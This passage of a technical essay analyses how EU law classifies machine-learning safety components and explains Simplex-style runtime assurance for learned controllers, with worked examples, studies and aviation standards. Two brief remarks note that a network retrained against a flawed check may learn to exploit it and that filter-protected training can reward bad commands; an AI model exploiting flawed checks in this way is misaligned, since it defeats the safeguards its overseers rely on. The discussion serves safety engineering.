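The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a camera that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze, which is the only kind TR 5469 allows inside a safety function.

Cristal Standards (2025), a standards firm, argues that the term covers trained models whether or not they keep learning, because training is a form of evolution and its results appear during operation. On this reading, most machine-learning components that perform safety functions need assessment by a notified body.

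The broad reading, which covers ordinary trained networks as well as components that learn in service, fits the purpose of Part A better. Under the narrow reading, a notified body would examine only components that learn in service, which a careful developer would avoid, and ordinary trained networks would fall outside the category written for machine learning. The narrow reading does have some support elsewhere in the regulation, which requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise after sale from the "intended evolution" of a product's behaviour, since a frozen network does not evolve after sale. But a manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading takes a considerable legal risk.

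### Whether an optimiser is a safety component

A second company offers a learned optimiser for the substation that shifts load between two transformers to reduce energy losses. It has no protective function, but shifting load incorrectly could overload a transformer.

The Digital Omnibus rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

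The provider determines the intended purpose, so the optimiser passes the first test easily. The result of the second test depends on the rest of the substation. If conventional relays disconnect an overloaded transformer before it catches fire, a faulty optimiser may cause a power cut but probably not a fire. If the optimiser can also change the relay settings, it could stop them from disconnecting the transformer, and its failure would clearly endanger people.

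The definition leaves open whether to judge a failure with the relays working or without them. Taking independent relays into account seems more reasonable, because otherwise almost every optimiser in a hazardous plant would be a safety component and the exclusion in Article 6(1a) would have little effect. But under the law a system either is a safety component or is not, whereas TR 5469 has a separate usage level for AI that makes a protective device act more often. An optimiser that doubles the number of overloads, and so the demands on the relays, could therefore fall outside the high-risk class.

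Commission guidance has not settled the matter. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026), two months before the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

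Law firms' accounts of the draft guidelines suggest different answers on whether the optimiser is a safety component. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the consequences of a malfunction can make a system a safety component even if it seems unrelated to safety. According to Cuatrecasas, however, AI in critical infrastructure must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to qualify, and the draft excludes functions that only inform or optimise. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that the provider must intend the system to be used as a safety component. An optimiser behind independent relays would therefore probably not be classed as high-risk. For an optimiser that could start a fire by itself, Article 6(1b) carries more weight than the guidelines, because it is binding law and they are still a draft.

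A learned optimiser that chooses a robot's speed and path is a clearer case. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component must be designed to perform a safety function, and its failure must also create a danger. The optimiser is not designed for a safety function, so its presence alone does not require a notified body to assess the robot. The manufacturer must still show that errors in the control logic cannot create a hazard, and could do so with conventional limits on speed and movement.

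### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The start date of the Machinery Regulation did not change.

The Omnibus also changed which law governs AI in machinery, by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in products under Section A. For products under Section B, which already included aircraft, lawmakers put corresponding requirements into the product law instead.

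The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on data, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months from January 2027, the robot's camera will therefore need assessment by a notified body but will not have to meet the new AI requirements.

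### Retraining

Suppose both companies retrain their networks every three months. If each new version needed a complete assessment, the camera's manufacturer would need twenty assessments in five years.

Under type examination in the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about every modification that may affect compliance or the validity of the certificate, and the body must approve it in an addition to the certificate. New weights in a network that detects people would almost certainly need this approval, though a change to the casing might not. The rule makes no exception for changes that the manufacturer planned in advance.

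A business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the assessment. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that need changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

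That definition suits mechanical changes better than changes to learned components. If a factory owner retrains the camera to ignore forklift trucks and it becomes worse at detecting crouching workers, the risk has increased. But restoring the old weights may fix the problem without a new guard, so the retraining might not count as substantial. The ban on hazardous changes to settings partly fills this gap, because it obliges the manufacturer to prevent such retraining.

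The AI Act is more permissive about planned changes. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. The Omnibus left these rules in place.

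The transformer network's provider could document a plan to retrain on new records every quarter, keep the same inputs and architecture, and release a version only if it recognises every one of 3,000 independent fault cases. One assessment could then cover twenty releases. Adding a new type of sensor would fall outside the plan and might require another assessment. Passing the test would give 95% confidence that a version misses fewer than one fault in a thousand, provided that the cases matched future faults and the provider had not tuned the network to them. Reusing the same cases every quarter would make such tuning harder to avoid.

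*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, proposes a similar arrangement for robots. An assessor would certify a region of acceptable behaviour, and the operator would keep measuring how far the robot's behaviour had drifted from it. Models that change often would be compared with a range of pre-approved changes, like the change control plans that America's Food and Drug Administration uses. A robot would need recertification if its surroundings became too different from the original test conditions, even if its software had not changed. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can compute the distance as a single number, so operators would have to infer it from several indirect measurements. This is a serious weakness for rare failures, which may leave no trace in those measurements until one occurs.

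Under the Digital Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could give a provider a reason not to retrain an old network, even when the grid has changed and retraining would make the network safer.

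### Objections to the two laws

Industry complains mainly about cost and duplication. In the recitals of the Omnibus, lawmakers accept much of this criticism. They acknowledge that delays to standards and national assessment systems had made the burden heavier than expected, that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, and that the old definition of a safety component risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. In response, they set later dates, changed the definition and moved machinery to Section B. They kept the substance of the AI requirements because they believe product law does not address problems such as unpredictable model behaviour.

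A manufacturer can also object that the law singles out a technology. A learned camera must be assessed by a notified body even if it misses fewer people than a conventional camera that its manufacturer assessed itself. This difference is defensible for now because established standards cover conventional cameras and their failures are easier to predict. It will be harder to defend once there are good standards for learned detectors.

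By functional-safety standards, the substation route looks too lenient. IEC 61508 calls for an independent assessor, whereas the AI Act lets a provider approve its own neural network for a task where a mistake could start a fire or cut off a city's electricity. A grid operator can still require an IEC 61508 assessment in its contract, but that is up to the operator. Authorities can also inspect the provider's documents, though they may do so only after an accident.

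A similar objection applies to the postponement, which lets companies install learned protective devices in substations until December 2027 without meeting the Act's high-risk duties. Lawmakers argue that providers could not reliably show compliance while standards and authorities were missing. That is a fair reason to delay the paperwork, but it is less convincing for simple duties such as keeping logs and reporting serious incidents, which would give assessors evidence about how these devices fail.

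## The Simplex architecture and its verified fallback

A manufacturer that cannot show that a learned controller is safe can use the Simplex architecture to keep the machine safe when the controller is wrong. Simplex, a widely used version of the back-up pattern in TR 5469, lets a complex controller run the machine only while a simple, verified controller could still take over and keep it safe. Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance because it checks an untrusted controller during operation and overrides it when needed.

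### Upgrading a running plant

In the 1990s, factories kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex to address this problem, which was unrelated to machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the change because the last edit to the control code had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars.

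The usual protection was to run the same software on several computers and use the majority's output. This voting does not catch systematic failures, and it works poorly for upgrades. New software has no effect while it runs on a minority of the computers, and once it runs on a majority, a bug in it brings down the system.

Sha and colleagues instead let the computers run different controllers, which could issue different commands as long as each kept the plant within the same safety limits. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members rewrote the control software while it ran and could insert any bug into the application. Their changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

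Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) generalized the idea. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the example of sorting a list. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts first, and a small verified program checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow verified program does the sorting, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

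Control commands are harder to check than sorted lists, because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha points out that it is enough to know that the plant will still be within the range the simple controller can stabilise. Simplex rejects any command that might take the plant out of that range and accepts all others.

Simplex is attractive for learned controllers because designers have to specify which states are unsafe, but not what the controller should do in every other state. This shorter specification can still be wrong. If its designers list only high pressure as unsafe, Simplex will not protect a chemical vessel from overheating.

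Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

### The three parts and the proof

A Simplex system consists of a complex controller, a fallback controller, and decision logic that chooses between them. The proof of safety depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Formally, it is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control.

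*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover stops in v²/2a. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², that is 0.2 m. The designers add 0.2 m of clearance and 1 cm for blind spots between sensors, so at top speed the rover is recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. At half that speed, 0.26 m is enough.

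Few plants have such a simple formula. For a linear plant, engineers often look for an ellipsoid, x^T P x ≤ 1, where x is the list of numbers that describes the plant's state and the matrix P sets the ellipsoid's size and shape. If the state changes under the fallback as x' = Ax, then V = x^T P x changes at the rate x^T(A^T P + PA)x. If that rate is negative for every state except zero, V keeps falling, so a state inside the ellipsoid, where V ≤ 1, stays inside. The ellipsoid must also fit within the safety limits, and the fallback's commands inside it must not exceed what the motors or valves can deliver.

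Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that, for linear plants with linear limits, engineers can find both the fallback and the switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. They know of no such direct method for nonlinear plants.

The rest of the proof concerns timing. Suppose the state is in the recoverable region now. At each check, the decision logic determines whether the complex controller could make the plant unsafe, or take the state out of the region, before the next check. If it could, the fallback takes over and keeps the state in the region. If not, the complex controller stays in charge, and the state will still be in the region at the next check. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the plant never becomes unsafe. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller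 works, so it holds even if that controller is a neural network or has many bugs.

### How early the switch must come

Consider a plant with a single state variable x that changes according to x' = x + u, where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1. Without control, x moves away from zero faster and faster. The safety limit is |x| ≤ 0.9.

The fallback pushes at full strength, so u is −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. At x = 0.9 this gives x' = −0.1, so the state moves back towards zero. The fallback can therefore hold any state up to the limit, so the recoverable region is |x| ≤ 0.9, or x²/0.81 ≤ 1 as an ellipsoid. Beyond |x| = 1, the plant's growth is stronger than the fallback's push.

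If the monitor checked continuously, the fallback could take over as late as x = 0.9. A real monitor checks at intervals, and in the worst case the complex controller pushes outwards at full strength between checks. Starting from a positive x, the state after T seconds is (x + 1)e^T − 1. To keep this at or below 0.9, the monitor must switch once x reaches 1.9e^(−T) − 1, which is 0.719 for checks every 0.1 seconds. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1, the threshold must be 0.1 lower, because the true state may be that much further out than the reading.

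| Time between checks | Switch at \|x\| = | Switch with a sensor error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.719 | 0.619 |
| 0.5 s | 0.152 | 0.052 |

With an accurate sensor, the complex controller can use 80% of the permitted range if checks come every 0.1 seconds, but only 17% if they come every 0.5 seconds. If checks are more than 0.64 seconds apart, no threshold is safe, because the controller could push the state from zero past the limit before the next check.

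### Checking and correcting individual commands

These thresholds are set for the worst possible command, so a monitor that reads the actual command can switch later. If the complex controller holds a command u until the next check, the state will then be (x + u)e^T − u. At x = 0.8, with checks every 0.1 seconds, any command up to about 0.15 keeps the state within 0.9, whereas a monitor using the fixed threshold would already have switched at 0.719.

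Phan and colleagues list three ways to make the check. Designers can shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state could move in one step, which resembles the fixed threshold. They can also simulate one step with the proposed command if the plant is predictable, or compute the set of all states it might reach if the plant is uncertain.

A safety filter does not hand over control. It replaces an unacceptable command with the closest acceptable one. Many filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive elsewhere. If the learned controller proposes u_p, the filter chooses the u that minimises (u − u_p)² while satisfying

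dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The state may approach the limit, but it must slow down as h shrinks and cannot cross the limit, where h is zero.

For the upper limit in the example, let h = 0.9 − x and α = 5. The condition becomes u ≤ 5(0.9 − x) − x. Suppose the learned controller always proposes u = 1. At x = 0.5 the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 0.8 it reduces the command to −0.3, and at 0.9 to −0.9. The fallback would have applied −1 as soon as it took over, so the filter interferes less. But the filter has to recalculate often. If it held −0.3 for half a second from x = 0.8, the state would reach 1.12, and no permitted command could bring it back.

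Mehmood and colleagues point out another weakness of such filters. With several constraints, the optimisation problem may have no solution, or the solver may fail to find a good one in time. The filter then provides no safe command, so a separate fallback is useful.

Barrier functions can also set the switching rule in a Simplex system. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) test this in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, using a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the voltage from the solar panels, and the fallback is a droop controller, a simple type that power engineers have long used. The decision logic predicts the barrier function's value one step ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches to the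 fallback if the result is zero or less.

To test whether the rule switches too early, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage towards the limit of 0.4944 kV. Over 100 runs, the rule switched at an average of 0.4921 kV, about three 3.2-millisecond steps before the voltage would have crossed the limit. With the trained network in control, the decision logic never switched during the performance tests. In the simplest configuration, the network settled the voltage in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the fallback. Simplex sacrifices little performance here because the voltage takes about 130 steps to reach the limit, which gives the monitor many chances to act.

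### Switching back and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stayed off after a switch until someone turned it on again, which is inconvenient if a learned controller makes occasional mistakes. Neural Simplex, from Phan and colleagues, returns control to the neural network once the state is far enough from the switching boundary, or once a simulation predicts no new switch for some time. Requiring one of these conditions, rather than just the absence of a reason to switch, prevents control from repeatedly switching back and forth.

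Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the fallback controls the system. The network keeps outputting commands, which are not executed. A simulation predicts each command's effect, and training penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

For the rover, the fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. After retraining, it reached its target 970 times, up from 865, and 8 times, down from 100, it made a move that would have triggered the fallback. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped much less. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the result is weaker evidence of how the network would perform on unfamiliar ground.

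A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback can only turn the pump off, because insulin can't be removed from the body once delivered. The monitor must therefore switch to it well before blood sugar falls too low. A deliberately undertrained network gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterward.

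On a simulated inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks with a filter that replaced every unrecoverable command and used only the replacement as a training example. When tested without the filter, these networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while networks penalized for their own bad commands issued none. The filter had protected the first group during training but had also kept their errors out of the training data. A clean record is therefore not a good enough reason to remove the filter from a controller that was trained behind one.

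An owner using Neural Simplex could argue for an exception to TR 5469's limits on learning in service, because retraining the network does not affect the proof. The assessor would still have to confirm that retraining cannot change the fallback or the decision logic. A network that trains or retries against a flawed check may also learn to exploit the flaw.

### Checks at run time in place of a proof

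Proving that the fallback is safe can be as hard as the original problem. Black-Box Simplex, from Mehmood and colleagues, does without that proof. It requires a safe plan at the start and then repeats the same steps:

1. The complex controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback proposes a sequence of further commands that should leave the system permanently safe.
3. The decision logic simulates the whole sequence, including the first command.
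4. If the sequence is safe, the system stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command from the last safe sequence.

The system therefore always has a plan it has already found to be safe. Both controllers can be wrong without causing an accident, as long as the simulation's model is right.

The main experiment simulates groups of F-16 aircraft that start evenly spaced around a circle and all fly towards the opposite side. The fallback uses neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose full version is a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers designed the system for two aircraft, so larger groups are a hard test. The initial safe plan is for every aircraft to fly clockwise circles forever. Mehmood and colleagues required a separation of 1,500 feet and compared the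 result with the networks acting alone.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three or 15 aircraft, the networks alone were unsafe, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft the required distance apart. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their direct routes. In another simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle in the same way. The decision logic rejected the proposed commands ten times, and every robot reached its target.

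The half-foot margin in the last row is meaningful only because the monitor's model matched the simulated aircraft exactly. In real flight, wind and sensor errors would require a larger margin. Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty to a simulation with seven robots, and computing all the positions the robots might reach took about two milliseconds. The robots' equations are linear, though, unlike an F-16's.

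Computing time is another limit. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. If the work grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, the laptop could simulate fifteen of them only about seven seconds ahead between commands, while crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. If the check were too slow, the aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plan, but they might spend much of the flight circling.

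### What the guarantee assumes

Every version of Simplex relies on a model of the plant. In the one-variable example, suppose x grows 20% faster than engineers thought, so the true equation is x' = 1.2x + u. At x = 0.9, the plant pushes x outwards at a rate of 1.08, but the fallback can push back at a rate of only 1. The state then escapes, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

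An outside disturbance has the same effect. If the state starts at 0.9, a steady push of 0.15 carries it past the limit. If the designers know of the disturbance beforehand, they can shrink the recoverable region to |x| ≤ 0.85 and, with checks every 0.1 seconds, switch at 0.66. The guarantee then covers only disturbances up to 0.15.

Damare and colleagues measured the gap between model and plant, using a detailed power simulator as the plant. In the configuration they used for the switching test, the voltages differed by at most 0.08% over 100 runs, while the switch came 0.46% below the limit. This is reassuring, but 100 runs do not prove that the difference is always so small. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) instead adds a monitor that estimates how uncertain the plant has become, along with a fallback that can tolerate some physical failures.

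The decision logic also has to know the state. The rover gets it from distance sensors, but a vehicle in traffic may need a neural network to recognise what is around it, and then the decision logic depends on a learned component too. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the run-time protection for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. They warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar surroundings inevitably affect the description of the world that this protection relies on.

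Finally, the fallback has to work when the system needs it. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback or the switch, that both run on time, and that the fallback functions correctly despite any fault on an agreed list. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) tests Simplex with deep neural networks on a pendulum and a rover. It separates the software on a shared computer by dividing the computer's cache and memory bandwidth.

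Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) write in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that much of the literature assumes the fallback and switching logic are correct, and that a system loses all its guarantees if its designers skip the verification. A plant owner should therefore ask for the proof and the model behind it before relying on the "Simplex" label. The proof would not settle whether an aviation authority would give certification credit for such an arrangement.

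### The cost of switching early

The main drawback of Simplex is reduced performance. Each allowance for slow checks, sensor errors or disturbances makes the system switch to the fallback controller further from the real limit, so the plant may spend more time under a controller that is slower or simply stops it.

Part of the loss arises because verification methods usually overestimate where the plant might go, so the region they can prove recoverable is smaller than the true one. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the proven region during operation. When the complex controller tries to enter a state outside it, the fallback takes over, and the system then tries to prove that the fallback would have been safe from that state too. If the proof succeeds, the system allows the state next time; otherwise, it searches for a short series of commands that would lead back into the region.

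In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) object that existing methods for designing fallbacks do not set a deadline for returning the plant to safety, or do not try to maximize the safe region. A deadline matters when staying near the limit is itself harmful, as in a vessel whose contents degrade when hot.

A more controversial reply is to let the safety layer use information from the learned layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a driving system whose safety layer detects obstacles with laser measurements and a verified geometric method. The safety layer brakes to a stop for any obstacle that the neural network has missed and that seems close enough to matter. But it has no lane information, so it also stops for cars parked safely to one side. Synergistic Simplex gives it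 the network's lane markings, so it eases off the throttle instead of braking for an obstacle in the next lane.

Bansal and colleagues tested three versions in a driving simulator and made the network miss a parked obstacle. Each version drove ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

| Version | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
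|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Safety layer without lane information | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information recovered most of the lost performance without causing a collision. The safety layer can also send information back to the learned layer, so that the planner can steer around an obstacle before the brakes come on. In a separate simulator, this let the car complete its route in 29 of 39 runs. The tests are small, and the proof assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors.

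The proof also covers only errors in detecting obstacles. It allows the safety layer to use lane markings because obstacle detection and lane detection do not use each other's output. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the new design is riskier than the old one when both functions fail, but they consider the increase marginal. Their formulas do not guarantee that it is small. If each fault has an even chance of affecting the next function in line, the neural network alone makes an unsafe decision 75% of the time when both functions fail. The older safety layer reduces this to 50%, while Synergistic Simplex reduces it only to 62.5%.

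Both functions also receive the same camera and laser data, so an unusual scene could cause errors in both at once. The proof's definition of independence does not exclude this kind of common-cause failure. Lane markings seem a reasonable input for a safety layer on a motorway with clear paint, but a manufacturer should measure how often the two functions fail together before relying on lane markings elsewhere.

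## Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aviation authorities normally approve aircraft software through design-time assurance. Before the aircraft enters service, its manufacturer shows that engineers specified, built and tested each component carefully enough. The required care depends on the component's design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions that do not affect safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the limit for the worst failures in commercial aviation as about one in 10^9 flight hours, a rate far too low for testing alone to demonstrate.

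Engineers have two ways to bring learned functions into this system. Runtime assurance puts approved equipment around the learned function, as Simplex does. Learning assurance extends the manufacturer's usual evidence to cover the training data and process.

### ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes a runtime assurance system that an authority could assess. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. It applies to any "complex function", meaning a function that has not been through accepted design assurance. This includes neural networks, and ordinary car parts whose source code the aircraft maker cannot obtain.

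F3269 surrounds the complex function with four assured components. Three of them, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, serve the same purpose as the decision logic and fallback in Simplex. The monitor may watch the complex function, the aircraft or both. The fourth component, an input manager, checks data from untrusted sources, for example by discarding a compass heading of 400 degrees.

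The designer sets two limits. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the runtime assurance system has failed. The inner one triggers the recovery early enough to allow for delays and sensor errors, as the switching threshold does in Simplex.

The designer must also work out where the protection is available and keep the aircraft there. F3269 defines this coverage as

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

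where each D_RF is the set of conditions in which one recovery function works, and each D_M is the set in which one monitor works. A condition is covered if at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work in it.

This formula can hide a gap if it is used carelessly. Suppose a drone has one monitor that detects when it leaves its permitted area and another that detects obstacles but works only in daylight. At night the area monitor and the return-home function still work, so night flight counts as covered under the formula, although nothing would stop the drone from hitting a mast. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, requires a monitor that can detect the complex function's misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery. To meet that condition, a designer would have to calculate coverage separately for each hazard.

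Runtime assurance moves the burden of proof from the complex function to the monitor, switch and recovery function around it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these components need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a flight controller would need DAL A, all three components do. The manufacturer can then change the complex function after certification with little or no further approval, which is a large advantage when that function is a network that developers retrain often.

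In one of the standard's examples, contributed by a software specialist at America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a machine-learning autopilot even keeps learning in flight. The recovery function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot as a second backup. In another example, from the German Aerospace Center, the recovery function for a cargo drone ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

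F3269 has limits as a route to approval. When the committee wrote it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions, so an authority still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The standard also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to compensate for a poor complex function. Hobbs and colleagues agree that some confidence in the primary controller is necessary, but neither source quantifies it.

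### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known runtime assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against failures by the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16 fighters in 2014. An appendix to F3269 uses ground collision avoidance as an example and treats the pilot as the unassured function, because even a licensed pilot may occasionally be disoriented or unconscious.

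Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery started at that moment, and compares it with a stored terrain map. The pilot keeps control until the predicted path barely clears the ground. The autopilot then rolls the wings level and pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, first told him to recover when the F-16 was at 12,500 feet. Auto GCAS acted at 9,000 feet, at about the time of the instructor's third call, and the F-16 recovered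 less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system acted several seconds after a person had seen the danger, because an earlier takeover would also have interrupted pilots who were flying low on purpose. If an aircraft dives at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second with its wings level, the autopilot might pull up at 5 g. Gravity offsets about 1 g, so the aircraft follows an arc with a radius of roughly 250²/(4 × 9.8), or 1,600 metres, and loses about 470 metres of height before it levels out. With 50 metres of clearance, the autopilot can wait until the aircraft is about 520 metres above the ground.

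If designers added a two-second safety margin, the system would take over at about 870 metres. It would unnecessarily take control from a pilot who planned to pull out at 800 metres. If this happened often, pilots would switch the system off. Auto GCAS's developers therefore ranked avoiding collisions below doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Waiting until the last moment limits these nuisance activations, but leaves less room for errors in the map or the prediction.

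By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots. This is strong evidence that an automatic monitor can take over a fast aircraft and safely return control to the pilot, but weaker support for replacing the pilot with an unproven neural network. The F-16 was already airworthy without Auto GCAS, and trained pilots rarely need it. A learned controller that headed for the ground once a week would trigger the recovery function far more often, including in conditions where it works less well.

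### A neural network under military airworthiness rules

The US military assesses aircraft against criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, which assumes that engineers can verify a control function directly. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a neural network could meet these criteria behind a safety filter called an active set invariance filter.

By the handbook's reasoning, an aircraft without a filter is safe if engineers have verified the properties of its controller and vehicle. With a filter, engineers verify fewer properties of the controller and vehicle, but must also verify those of the filter. Rowanhill and colleagues examined whether the handbook's own methods would be practical for a complex network under the relevant criteria in sections 14 (system safety) and 15 (computer systems). The methods were impractical for two criteria, so the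 researchers developed a structured argument that the filter makes up for the missing evidence.

| Criteria | Outcome for a network behind the filter |
|---|---|
| 15.2.3, on verifying every function of the system | The argument can satisfy it |
| 14.3.3, on software's contribution to hazardous events | The argument satisfies it only for hazards that the filter prevents |
| Other relevant criteria in sections 14 and 15 | The handbook's usual methods are enough |
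| Sections 4 and 6, on systems and control behaviour | The study did not analyse them |

The limitation on 14.3.3 is important because a filter that keeps two aircraft 30 metres apart supports only the claim that the network will not make them collide. Unless the designers also add constraints for other hazards, such as running out of fuel or overstressing a wing, engineers have to find other evidence that the network will not cause them, which is the task they wanted to avoid.

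The argument proceeds one step at a time, like the Simplex proof. It requires a correct barrier function for each constraint, and it must always be possible to satisfy all the constraints at once. Engineers must also show that their models of the aircraft and its disturbances are good enough, and that the aircraft follows commands closely.

The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. The largest group is proofs, equations and other mathematical analysis, and much of the rest is reviews and simulations. Certifying the filter therefore takes considerable work, but engineers do not have to repeat most of it when they retrain the network.

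Rowanhill and colleagues studied an abstract design rather than a particular aircraft, and they made no application to a military authority. They acknowledge that experts and regulators must judge the quality of any such argument. Because the study omits sections 4 and 6, it also leaves open whether the network could meet the criteria that deal most directly with control. The study shows that a filter can replace some of the missing evidence, but it does not show that the whole aircraft would pass.

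### Do agents come to depend on the filter?

The network's training matters if some confidence in the network is still necessary. Developers who use reinforcement learning may want the filter on during training, because a learner that tries random commands could destroy the aircraft. But the learner then rarely encounters the results of its mistakes. If the filter corrects a bad command and the aircraft reaches its target, the training procedure may reward the bad command.

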